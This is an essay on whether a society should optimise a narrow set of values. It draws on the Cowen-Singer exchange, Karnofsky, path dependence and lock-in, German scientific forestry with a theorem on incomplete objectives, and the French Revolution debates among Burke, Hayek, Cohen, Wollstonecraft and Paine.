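# Optimising a civilisation toward a narrow set of values, and what may be lost

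## The question and its terms

A society can organise itself around one goal or many. In the simplest case, it either puts all its effort into a single good, such as the total happiness of everyone alive, or keeps a mixture of goods that its members cannot rank against one another, such as happiness, liberty, knowledge, friendship, and old languages and landscapes. Pursuing a single good makes it clear how to use the next acre of land or hour of labour, but people may destroy valuable things that their goal leaves out. They would keep more of what they have by pursuing a mixture, but might never make much progress in any particular direction. Philosophers have argued over versions of this choice since Plato described his ideal republic.

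An exchange between the economist Tyler Cowen and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer illustrates how far valuing a single good can lead. Cowen, borrowing a question from the philosopher Bernard Williams, supposed that aliens were coming to Earth who might do away with human beings and might be happier here than people could ever be. He said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer answered. Readers argued over the exchange in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a post by the philosopher William MacAskill announcing his essay series *Better Futures*. One reader found Singer's answer chilling. Another replied that Singer was only choosing a side in a war that was coming anyway, and had not said he would start it. On either reading, someone who counts only total happiness has no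 reason to prefer human beings to happier aliens. Anyone who counts other goods as well has to weigh them against happiness, which nobody quite knows how to do.

A *value target* is the list of things that a society, or those who steer it, aim to increase. A *narrow target* omits much of what people have reason to value. *Optimising* means increasing the things on that list as far as resources allow, rather than just improving on the present.

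### Three claims

One claim is that a society which optimises a narrow target will discard its inherited practices. An *inherited practice* is an institution, custom, right or body of know-how that people built up over generations and still use. Such practices take up land, labour and patience, and a planner who looks only at the target sees what they cost and little of what they give. (Age is no proof of merit, of course. Slavery was an inherited practice too.)

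The opposing claim is that a society without a direction drifts or stalls. It drifts when competition between firms and between states leads it somewhere nobody chose. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill fears this outcome in the case of very advanced artificial intelligence. He also doubts that piecemeal reform, fixing the most urgent problems one at a time and correcting mistakes along the way, will help people decide which of several huge problems to put first. A society stalls when people fix its worst problems and settle for the result. Medieval Europeans dreamed of Cockaigne, a land of endless food and youth, and MacAskill remarks that rich countries today would probably look like Cockaigne to a medieval peasant, though they are very far from perfect.

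The last claim is that early choices of values can persist, perhaps for as long as civilisation does. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical reading of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, Schliesser (2022) says this claim assumes that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. Schliesser calls all of this contentious. If the claim is true, a bad target would do harm for longer and a missed opportunity might never come back.

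### Optimising and improving

Holden Karnofsky's *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) describes a small case of the first claim. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and Karnofsky was one of its funders. He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. In his example, 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians conclude that their theory supports honesty and 20 per cent conclude that it does not. He expects the result to be an unusually dishonest community, and adds that the dishonest fifth might change the calculation for everybody else.

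The harm done by pursuing a narrow target can depend on how far the pursuit goes. Suppose that a society divides 100 units of resources between happiness and everything else, and that each is worth the square root of what the society spends on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. It starts with 36 units on happiness and 64 on the rest, for a total value of 6 + 8 = 14. A reformer who cares only about happiness moves 13 units across, and the total rises to √49 + √51, or about 14.1. An optimiser with the same target moves all 64 units, and the total falls to 10. This result depends on the square root. If every unit were worth the same wherever it went, the optimiser would have done no damage. The harm therefore depends a good deal on whether the goods that a society leaves off its list are ones whose last units are worth the most.

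The target in the example, happiness, was narrow but not wrong, because happiness is worth having. A wrong target is something worthless or bad, such as a ruler's glory, and even a little effort spent on it does no good. People should give up a wrong target, but they can add other values to a narrow one or pursue it less hard. Historians cannot always tell whether a disaster was caused by a narrow target, a wrong one, or the planners' factual mistakes.

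Karnofsky considers a defence of optimising: either honesty and trust serve the target, in which case a competent optimiser will protect them, or they don't, in which case perhaps their loss doesn't matter. He answers that people can damage a goal by spreading it, since even a minority who draw dishonest conclusions from it can do serious harm. In practice, he thinks, most members of the movement are moderate people who avoid these traps. One reader went further, telling him that the wish to be liked and to live a normal life really pushes members towards too much moderation. Karnofsky also refuses to judge honesty only by its usefulness, writing that it usually has good effects and is also "just good".

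That last remark applies to much more than honesty. Villagers may value their old rules for sharing water because the rules secure a harvest. If a pipe secures the same harvest, they have lost little. But they may value their language and its songs for their own sake, and then no replacement makes up for the loss, however well it carries information. Many achievements are valued both for their effects and for their own sake. When someone complains that a revolution or a plan destroyed something precious, it helps to ask which kind of value they mean, because a good substitute makes up only for the lost effects.

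### Path dependence and lock-in

*Path dependence* means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The economic historian Paul David brought the idea to wide attention with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an essay on the typewriter keyboard. He accepted that the decisive events might be far in the past and mostly due to chance.

Railway track is an everyday example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts that the rails on more than half of the world's routes are 4 feet 8½ inches apart, although engineers have usually favoured something wider. George Stephenson had worked with that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it when he built railways. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the width survives because new wheels have to fit old track, new track has to fit old wheels, and a railway gains by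 matching its neighbours.

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this into a simple model, which Puffert reproduces. Adopters arrive one after another and choose between two techniques, each of which yields more the more people have already chosen it. Technique A yields 10 to its first adopter and 1 more for every ten earlier adoptions. Technique B yields only 4 at first, but 3 more for every ten. After thirty adoptions each, the two would yield the same, and after ninety each, B would yield 31 and A 19. But the first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, so B never gains enough adopters to become the better choice. The model bears on stalling as much as on persistence, because adopters who each make the best available choice together miss the better outcome.

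Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argued that such traps were rare because people have foresight and can coordinate. Whoever owned technique B, for example, could sell it below cost to early adopters and earn the money back later. They also disputed the keyboard story, citing ergonomic studies that give the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of at most two to six per cent. Puffert replies that in the disputed cases people usually could not foresee the payoffs. It is hard to say how much of this carries over from machines to values. Nobody owns a moral outlook as a firm owns a patent, though governments and churches have subsidised theirs, and people with different values will disagree about which outcome is better. Even within economics, as Puffert (2024) notes, a path-dependent outcome may be inefficient by some criteria and not by others.

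*Lock-in* is a strong form of path dependence, in which an event greatly reduces the number of long-run outcomes that remain likely. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill compares it to the setting of molten glass, which a glassblower can give many shapes while it is hot but which is much harder to change afterwards. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) takes the term to mean a future point at which the values that control actions stop changing. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, uses the term more loosely. It allows that a society may go on changing after lock-in, as long as the range of likely destinations has shrunk, and it draws no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence. People also don't have to be trapped for lock-in to occur, and MacAskill's central cases include rulers who could change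 a society but never will.

History seems to count against this idea, since civilisation has changed constantly. MacAskill accepts this, but compares civilisation to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves wildly for a while and then always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. He expects it to end because of his predictions about future technology, especially artificial intelligence.

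### What persistence costs

Those who think about the very long term care about all this because a mistake that persists costs more than one that people correct. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put the reasoning into a formula for the change in value, ΔV, that an event brings about through some feature of the world:

$$\Delta V = \text{significance} \times \text{persistence} \times \text{contingency}$$

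Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that is due to the event, and significance is the average value, or harm, per unit of the time that the event adds. Suppose a law does one unit of harm a year and exists only because of a single vote. If a later parliament repeals it after 20 years, the vote caused 20 units of harm. If nobody repeals it for 20,000 years, the vote caused 20,000 units, and a law only a twentieth as harmful would still have caused 1,000. The vote causes less harm if the law is less contingent on it. If parliament would have passed the same law ten years later anyway, with the same date of repeal, the vote in the 20-year case added only half of the law's duration and 10 units of harm.

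*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on whether preventing extinction should come before every other long-term aim, gives a sharper example. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench more authoritarian control over citizens, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If the future without such a government has value K provided humanity survives, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99K and accepting it gives 0.95K, so on these numbers people should live with the risk. The 5 per cent is stipulated, and the result depends on the loss being permanent. If citizens could dissolve the government after a century and recover what they had lost, and civilisation then had a very long future,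 the government would have removed the risk while barely reducing the total value of the future.

Someone who accepts this reasoning has a strong motive to pick a good destination soon and steer for it, which is roughly what utopians have always wanted to do. In his post announcing *Better Futures*, MacAskill concedes that such work can seem "creepily Utopian" and that some utopian movements of the 20th century were "extraordinarily harmful". In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing today to one particular vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society could steer itself to a near-best future without knowing beforehand what that future looks like. He also argues in the essay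 that a flourishing future is unlikely to come about by default because it is a "narrow target", by which he means one that is hard to hit, a different sense of "narrow" from the one defined above.

### The choice of cases

Invented laws and railway gauges are of limited use for testing the three claims. A better test needs real societies, with both failures and successes among them, because failures alone would make every ambition look reckless and successes alone would hide the risks. Critics of grand designs often cite German scientific forestry, the French Revolution and China's Great Leap Forward. China's reforms after 1978 went far better, under the same ruling party and only about two decades after the Leap. The British abolition of slavery was also a success, and its campaigners set out to destroy an inherited practice for a moral aim.

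The other cases are proposals or arguments with no outcomes to check, so they can be judged only by their reasoning. They include Cowen's plan to pursue economic growth within fixed rights, a future that consists of one best life repeated over and over, and the argument that people will reach a near-best future only by aiming at it. Two more concern how to decide: a constitution that artificial intelligence would enforce, and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. The historical cases are a handful of episodes picked because they ended differently. They can show that a narrow target or a lack of direction can do harm, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does.

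## German scientific forestry and the goods left out of a target

In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage their rulers' forests for a steady income from timber. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which grew very well at first but, according to the political scientist James C. Scott in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), much worse later. Scott uses the story as a parable about states that remake the world to fit their records.

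### From counting trees to planting rows

Scott dates the new forestry to about 1765–1800. Before then, foresters had divided a forest into as many equal plots as the trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. But maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly spread, so officials could not predict their revenue. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had his assistants count the trees in a sample plot. They walked through it abreast with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size stood on the plot. He used those counts to estimate the timber in the whole forest. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters compiled tables of growth and yield.

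Real woods were less uniform than the trees in the tables, so foresters planted forests to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The old forests had been about three-quarters broadleaved, with oak, beech, hornbeam and linden. Norway spruce and Scots pine replaced them across much of Germany during the 19th century. Foresters had originally seen spruce as a way to revive exhausted mixed woods, but the first crop was so profitable that few tried to bring the mixture back.

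A crop could take eighty years to mature, and the trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted the second one. A forester whom Scott quotes says the trouble took about a century to show up clearly. The forester puts the decline at one or two quality grades over two or three generations of pure spruce, a loss of 20 to 30 per cent of production.

Scott attributes the delay to the fertile soil left by the forest that the first spruces replaced. Fallen wood, leaf litter, fungi, insects and birds had built up that soil over a very long time, and foresters were now clearing away the dead wood and underbrush that helped to renew it. Yields stayed high while the soil's fertility lasted. Uniform stands were also easier for storms to flatten and for specialised pests to overrun. German foresters noticed these problems before anyone else did. They put up nest boxes, reintroduced spiders and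 raised ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after, but they kept planting a single species of conifer.

### What the accounts left out

The accounts recorded wood that the state could sell. Villagers also used the forest to feed leaves to their cattle, gather fruit, cut branches for fences and kindling, make medicines from bark and roots, and collect sap for resin. They grazed animals there, hunted, made charcoal, worshipped and took refuge. Hardly any of this brought in revenue, so a forester could end these uses and see only an improvement in his figures. The villagers lost them as soon as the mixed forest was gone, about a century before anyone noticed a loss of timber.

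The foresters neglected both the soil and the villagers' grazing, but these omissions call for different remedies. Timber depended on healthy soil, so a forester who cared only about timber would have protected the soil if he had understood it. Karnofsky considered this defence of optimising. But better science would not have led the same forester to protect grazing, which did nothing for timber. Someone had to add grazing to the forester's goals or give the villagers a right to it that he could not override.

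### The arithmetic of an omitted good

A simple example shows how pursuing a target can harm the goods it leaves out. Suppose timber, grazing, wild foods and medicines compete for one unit of land, and each produces value equal to the square root of its share. An equal split gives each good a value of √¼, or 0.5, for a total of 2. If the forester gives all the land to timber, its value doubles to 1, but the other three fall to zero, so the total is 1. An official who measures only timber will report that the forest is twice as good, when its total value has halved.

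The forester does much of this damage at the very end. If timber takes a share *x* and the other three goods divide the rest equally, the total value is

$$V(x) = \sqrt{x} + 3\sqrt{\frac{1-x}{3}}$$

At *x* = 0.9 the total is about 1.5. Raising timber's share of the land from 25 to 90 per cent therefore lowers the total by about half a unit, and giving timber the last tenth lowers it by another half. A forester who left that tenth alone would lose only about 5 per cent of his timber. As in the earlier two-good example, the result depends on diminishing returns.

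Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. Their model describes a person who gives a robot an incomplete list of goals, but a ministry can stand in for the robot. The model has *L* goods, and people's welfare, *U*, rises with each of them. The goods compete for a limited capacity, *C*. The robot receives a fixed target that covers only some of the goods, and it raises that target as far as it can.

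If this process settles down, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted good slightly, use the freed capacity to increase a good on the list, and score higher. This may be tolerable if the minimum is tolerable, but the main theorem concerns cases where it isn't. For any level of welfare, however low, if even one omitted good can fall far enough, complete optimisation will eventually bring welfare down to that level or below it, whichever goods are on the list.

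The theorem holds exactly when, for every level of welfare, the feasible states at or above that level form what mathematicians call a compact set. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction must end up with something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this, in the following sense. Define the sensitivity of good *i* as the welfare it adds per unit of capacity it uses:

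$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

where *sᵢ* is the amount of the good. The condition is that sensitivity never rises, and shrinks towards zero, as the amount grows. The goods must also contribute to welfare and use up capacity independently of one another, and an extra unit of any good must always use at least some fixed amount of capacity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. As in the smaller forest example, welfare rises at first, because the website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and can spare some of each, and then it falls. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe.

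### Where a society departs from the model

No state optimises completely. Villagers near the German forests went on grazing animals, poaching firewood and making charcoal, and Scott concedes that the foresters never fully carried out their plan. Many losses are also limited. In the forest example, no good can fall below zero, so the total can be bad but cannot fall below 1. The model also includes only one person's welfare, whereas in Prussia the treasury gained and the villagers lost.

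The model also does not account for what happened to the soil. It assumes that more of an omitted good always means less capacity for the rest, but richer soil makes more timber possible. In the square-root example, timber doubles and stays doubled, whereas Scott's foresters supposedly lost some of their timber too, because they had depleted the soil it needed.

Societies can also change their targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this helps. If people keep switching the target to the goods with the highest sensitivity, and the robot wastes nothing, they can guarantee improvement for as long as the sensitivities differ. But the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react. Foresters worked slowly by most standards, yet they had planted a second crop before they could see what was wrong with the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose holding every omitted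 good at its present level while the robot pursues its target. That would have suited the villagers, but the researchers admit that it is hard to protect many goods when nobody has listed them.

### The wood shortage and the disputed decline

Scott supplies part of a serious defence of the foresters. Officials in the late 18th century believed that wood was running short. Felling had degraded many old forests, regrowth was disappointing, and governments sponsored competitions to design more efficient stoves. Scott also grants that the new plantations reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply. Comparing them with a healthy mixed forest may therefore be unfair. If overuse had left the old forest with a fifth of its capacity, split equally among the four goods, its total value would be 4 × √0.05, or about 0.9. Even a plantation that produced only timber, worth 1, would then be an improvement,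 although a restored mixed forest, worth 2, would have been better.

Historians disagree about how real the shortage was. *Sustainability in the Anthropocene* treats the wood shortages of the 17th and 18th centuries as a "visible crisis". Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, lists the many alarms about "wood famine" among the subject's open questions, and some historians suspect that states exaggerated the danger to control the supply. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, call the idea that over-exploitation made scientific forestry necessary a frequent trope in foresters' histories of themselves. They also report that forest cover in European countries typically shrank until modern forestry arrived and then grew again, and that this reversal came early in the German states. The reversal usually coincided with industrialisation and the growth of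 cities, so forestry may not have been its only cause.

The foresters cared about the future, even though their target was narrow. *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011) notes that scholars usually trace the German idea of lasting yield to Hanns Carl von Carlowitz's forestry manual of 1713, half a century before Scott's story begins.

The fall in timber yields, which gives Scott's parable its sting, is also in doubt. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, serious evidence of a decline first appeared in Germany in the 1920s, but later investigations "have not confirmed an extensive problem". Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, traces the alarm to a 1923 study of second and third crops of spruce in Saxony, and says that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites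 that did not suit it. (These are not really two independent witnesses, since both rely heavily on Evans's own research in Swaziland.)

In South Australia, second crops of pine grew about 30 per cent less than the first. Researchers blamed weeds and the burning of organic matter. After managers changed their methods and used better stock, later crops outgrew the first. FAO concluded that poor practice explained most reported declines and that there was no widespread evidence against plantations as such. The records are limited, though, because few foresters measured the same plot from one crop to the next.

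FAO reports that European forests now generally grow faster than they did fifty years earlier. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, attribute the acceleration since 1870 to warmer temperatures, longer growing seasons and other effects of climate change. Faster growth seems hard to reconcile with ruined soil, but warming could have hidden some of the damage. FAO also credits the end of litter raking, the inherited practice of removing leaves and needles from the forest floor.

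Scott's warning about relying on one species has held up better than his figures for the decline. *The future of the German spruce* (Timber-Online, 2025) reports that Germany's spruce stock fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022 as the climate changed, and may halve from 2050. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that, which is a reason to plant several species. But the stock of pine rose over the same period, so not every plantation species has suffered.

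Almost all the evidence against the decline concerns wood. Evans calls this sustainability in the "narrow sense" and thinks plantations with several species and uses will often be more appropriate. If the soil recovered completely, Scott would be wrong about the timber, but the villagers would still have lost their grazing and medicines.

### Scott's four conditions

Scott tells the forest story to prepare for far worse ones, such as the Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He argues that a full-scale disaster needs four things at once:

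- The state has simplified nature and society enough to administer them, using tools such as maps, registers and standard measures.
- Its planners believe in what he calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
- The state is authoritarian, and both willing and able to force the design on people.
- Civil society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse.

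He does not object to registers and maps in themselves, since a welfare state needs them as much as a despot does. He even thinks that high modernists could spur useful reform where they had to negotiate with organised citizens. The four conditions explain how planners impose a design. He argues that the design then fails because planners who know only the formal rules suppress skills and customs that they need. Every workplace and village depends on *tacit knowledge*, the knowledge in these skills and customs that people cannot fully state. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers do exactly what the rulebook requires and production nearly stops.

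*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets*, a post on the Progress Forum, compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on undergrowth, drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist. On this view the authoritarian state is the arsonist, and Scott should have aimed his book at it. The forests offer some support for this, since the foresters were confident in their tables but could not keep the villagers out, and the result was nothing like a famine. But although Prussia was no democracy, the foresters' plan did not depend on a despot. Scott himself says that the logic of state forestry was virtually identical to that of commercial exploitation. A private owner who wanted as much timber as possible would have planted the same rows of spruce, and the villagers would still have lost their grazing.

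## The French Revolution and the argument for inherited institutions

Between 1789 and 1795, the French revolutionaries replaced most of their country's old institutions in the name of reason and of rights they believed everyone had. This was much faster than the change in Germany's forests, where foresters took most of the 19th century to replace mixed woods with spruce and pine. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, answered the revolutionaries in 1790 with what is still the best-known argument for keeping inherited institutions.

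### What the revolutionaries replaced

Before 1789, French peasants owed dues to their lords and tithes to the Church. Guilds decided who could practise a trade, and each province had its own laws, taxes and measures. On 4 August 1789 the new National Assembly voted to end the feudal order. In practice it cancelled only some of the dues and told peasants to buy their way out of the rest. Many stopped paying, and in 1793 a later assembly, the Convention, cancelled the remaining dues without compensating the lords.

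In November 1789 the Assembly took over the Church's property, which included somewhere between 6 and 10 per cent of France's land. Its most pressing reason was that the state was nearly bankrupt. The deputies issued paper money backed by the land, which they began to sell. But the Church had used its income to support hospitals, schools and alms for the poor, and the deputies promised that the nation would provide for the poor instead. A committee drew up plans for public relief, but war and inflation left too little money to carry them out. The Convention then took the hospitals' endowments, and two years later its successors returned what remained unsold.

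The new calendar of October 1793 had twelve months of thirty days, each divided into three ten-day weeks, with a few extra days at the end of the year. Workers who had rested every Sunday would now have 36 regular days of rest a year instead of 52.

| Inherited practice | What the revolutionaries did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal dues | Cancelled some in 1789 and the rest in 1793 | They never returned |
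| Church land | Took it in 1789 and sold it | The buyers kept it, and Napoleon's agreement with the pope in 1801 confirmed their titles |
| Provinces | Divided France into 83 departments in 1790 | France still has departments |
| Guilds | Abolished them in March 1791, and banned workers' associations in June | The guild system never returned, but trade unions remained illegal until 1884 |
| Seven-day week and Christian calendar | Introduced the ten-day week in 1793 | Officials got Sundays back in 1802, and the old calendar returned in 1806 |
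| Hospital endowments | Took them in July 1794 | Hospitals recovered the unsold property from October 1796 |
| Local weights and measures | Adopted metric units in 1795 | Napoleon allowed modified customary units in 1812, and metric units became compulsory again in 1840 |

Metric units and the ten-day week came from the same enthusiasm for the number ten, but only the metric units survived, so the principle behind a reform is a poor guide to whether it will last. People lost something when they gave up their old measures. In some districts they had measured a field by the days it took to plough, which a farmer might find more useful than its area. But a farmer could still remember the ploughing time, and merchants gained a great deal from using the same units everywhere. The ten-day week gave most people very little in return for their lost Sundays, and it differed from the week used in neighbouring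 countries.

The reforms that lasted also tended to have defenders. Peasants who had stopped paying dues and families who had bought church land had good reason to resist a return to the old order. Similar path dependence kept Stephenson's railway gauge in use, but in France people were protecting their property.

During the Terror of 1793–94, courts also sentenced about 17,000 people to death, and many more died in prison or in civil war. Historians still disagree about how much to blame these deaths on the revolutionaries' ideas and how much on foreign invasion, debt and hunger.

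### Burke's argument from ignorance

Burke wrote before most of this had happened. His book appeared on 1 November 1790 (Canavan, 1999, *Burke and the French Revolution I*), when France still had its king, its guilds and the seven-day week.

Burke's argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* starts with the limits of a single mind. He says the English are afraid to let people live on their own "private stock of reason" because they suspect that each person's stock is small, and that people would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital" of nations and ages. A reformer, however clever, has one lifetime of experience, while a custom may contain the corrections of thousands of people who each ran into a different problem.

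The people who shaped inherited institutions mostly left no record of their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke thought institutions hold a practical wisdom that people mostly cannot put into theory, and certainly not in advance. He called this "latent wisdom" and found it even in prejudice, by which he meant a judgement people have ready before a case comes up. People have duties whose original purpose they have forgotten, if anyone ever knew it. So when a critic cannot see what an institution is for, that is only weak evidence that it does nothing.

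A critic cannot find out what an old institution does by abolishing it and watching for a year or two. Burke warned that political changes often take effect slowly, that some arrangements that look harmful do good in the long run, and that attractive schemes often end badly. If he was right, nobody can estimate beforehand what a society will lose by destroying an old institution. The foresters had the same problem with their soil, although they had tables of timber yields to check.

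Burke thought that a state had to be able to change in order to preserve itself, and he admired the English revolution of 1688, which he regarded as a restoration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted reformers to study the particular people and circumstances involved and to leave themselves a way of correcting the plan. He accepted that people had rights, but not that the same list suited every country. He wrote that liberties and restrictions vary with time and circumstance, so no abstract rule can settle them.

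Burke also denied that the living were free to do as they liked with what they had inherited. He described the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, which the living may not dissolve when it suits them, as they could a partnership to trade in pepper and coffee. Some writers on the long-term future have taken up this idea.

Burke warned that discipline in the French army was collapsing, and that some popular general would eventually win the soldiers' loyalty and become master of the country. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power nine years later. The prediction is good evidence of Burke's political judgement but weaker evidence for latent wisdom, because he was reasoning from a mutinous army that everybody could see.

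Not knowing all the effects of an old institution is not in itself a reason to keep it. Suppose an abbey costs a town 10 units a year and provides visible benefits worth 8. It may also have hidden effects. If these are as likely to be a harm of 3 as a benefit of 3, they cancel out on average, and the town should close the abbey. If the hidden effects are worth 3 on average, the abbey provides 11 and the town should keep it. Burke therefore needs a reason to think the unknown effects of old institutions are usually good. His reason is that people keep testing their customs against experience and mend the ones that fail.

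### Hayek on knowledge that nobody can collect

In 1945 the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek described a related problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that no planner ever has complete information about what people want and what they can produce, though economists often assumed this when they asked how a planner should divide up a society's resources. Hayek wrote that this information exists only in pieces held by separate people, and that much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place".

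His examples are a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows about opportunities that may last only a few days. Either of them could tell a planning office what he knew, but the information would be out of date before the office could act on it. Knowledge can therefore be dispersed without being tacit. A craftsman's feel for his material is often both, since only he has it and he cannot fully explain it.

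Hayek thought that prices solved much of the problem. If a tin mine closes, or someone discovers a new use for tin, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin or look for substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why. Nobody designed this system, and Hayek believed that people had stumbled upon it and learned to use it before they understood it. He made a similar claim about other practices, writing that civilisation rests on habits and institutions that had proved successful in their own sphere.

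Hayek's mechanism is more exact than Burke's. Burke was mostly concerned with knowledge that builds up over generations, while Hayek was concerned with knowledge spread among many people at the same moment. On Hayek's account, the plans most at risk are those that require a central office to make decisions that depend on changing local facts. A plan to take over every farm is therefore at greater risk than a law that lets anybody open a bakery, even if the law began as a philosopher's idea and was passed quickly.

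The mechanism therefore supports some of the revolutionaries' reforms. A guild could stop a weaver from using a better method he had discovered, so when the deputies abolished the guilds, they allowed more people to act on what they knew. Turgot, a royal minister, had abolished most guilds in 1776, but the king restored them within months. Someone who agrees with Hayek about prices could side with Turgot against an institution several centuries old. Hayek's later view was less friendly to this kind of reform. According to *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011), he argued in 1960 that institutions have to evolve and that nobody can design them.

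### Cohen's reason to keep what is valuable

Suppose Burke is wrong, and a commission of experts can discover everything an old institution does. They study an abbey and conclude that a new building on the site would do slightly more good in every respect. Burke could no longer appeal to hidden benefits, but the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen would still have a reason to keep the abbey.

Somewhat surprisingly for a Marxist, Cohen (2011) defends conservatism in *Rescuing conservatism*, arguing for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. A review of his *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes three grounds for this bias. A valuable thing deserves regard as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value it has. It may also matter to certain people because of their relationship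 with it. And people should accept some things as given, rather than treat everything as material to be reshaped.

Most people reason like this about their friends. Hardly anyone would exchange an old friend for a stranger who was a little wittier and kinder, and their reason would not be that the friend might have undiscovered qualities. Cohen extends this attitude to valuable things in general, including those a person has no particular attachment to.

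The bias can be written as a simple rule. Let *V*(old) be the value of the existing thing, *V*(new) the value of its replacement, and *b* the strength of the bias. Leaving aside the cost of the work, people should replace the old thing only if

$$V(\text{new}) > V(\text{old}) + b$$

If the abbey is worth 10 and *b* is 2, a replacement worth 11 is not good enough, but one worth 15 is. Someone who only maximises value sets *b* at zero. Cohen never gave a number for *b*. He asked readers not to expect him to say how far this consideration should prevail over others, in a passage that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about a draft of the paper. The bias gives little help in hard cases without some idea of its strength.

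The French Revolution provides a good case for inherited institutions. The abbey church at Cluny in Burgundy, begun in 1088, had for centuries been the largest church in Christendom. The revolutionaries closed the abbey, the state sold it in 1798, and the buyers pulled down most of the church for its stone. Even someone who thinks France had too many monks may feel that the demolition destroyed something irreplaceable.

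Some revolutionaries also worried about what the Revolution was destroying. In 1794 Henri Grégoire, a priest and member of the Convention, popularised the word "vandalism" in a report on the destruction of art and books. But a few months earlier he had presented a report on how to wipe out France's regional languages. He estimated that at least six million people in the countryside did not know French, and he wanted every citizen to be able to read the laws. People could have learned French for that purpose without giving up Breton or Occitan.

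On Cohen's view, a planner goes wrong by treating valuable things as interchangeable, and a longer list of goals would not solve this problem. A forester who leaves grazing off his list can add it, but a planner who adds beauty to his will still demolish Cluny as soon as somebody designs a slightly more beautiful church to replace it.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply without giving up the aim of maximising value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. Cluny would then be worth more than any new church, because a new church would lack its seven centuries of history. This explains many of the cases without any special bias. Sass grants, though, that people may feel a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote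 them.

Cohen's argument protects less than Burke's. It covers valuable things that exist now, including the results of past revolutions, and Cohen did not extend it to injustice. By 1815 many French people had grown up with the departments and the new civil law. If these were valuable, Cohen's argument favoured keeping them, and a royalist could not use it to argue for bringing the provinces back.

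### Who paid for the old order

Burke's critics objected that he judged the old order from the viewpoint of those who benefited from it. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* within a month of his book. She cited English customs as old as the ones he praised. The game laws let landowners keep game for sport while it ate their poorer neighbours' crops. The navy's press gangs seized labouring men whose only property was their freedom to work. She accused Burke of weeping for the downfall of queens while ignoring ordinary misery, and pointed out that an appeal to ancestral custom would also protect slavery.

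Thomas Paine, an English-born supporter of the American Revolution, replied with *Rights of Man* in 1791. He wrote that Burke, in sympathising with the French court, "pities the plumage, but forgets the dying bird". Paine also rejected Burke's idea of a partnership with the dead, arguing that every generation had to be free to act for itself and that no parliament could bind people not yet born.

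Wollstonecraft and Paine could accept much of what Burke said about hidden knowledge and still oppose him. Suppose a lord's family has spent four centuries learning exactly how much grain it can take without driving the peasants off the land. That is practical wisdom, and some of it is certainly tacit, but it is of no use to the peasants. People need to know whom an institution serves before they rely on its wisdom.

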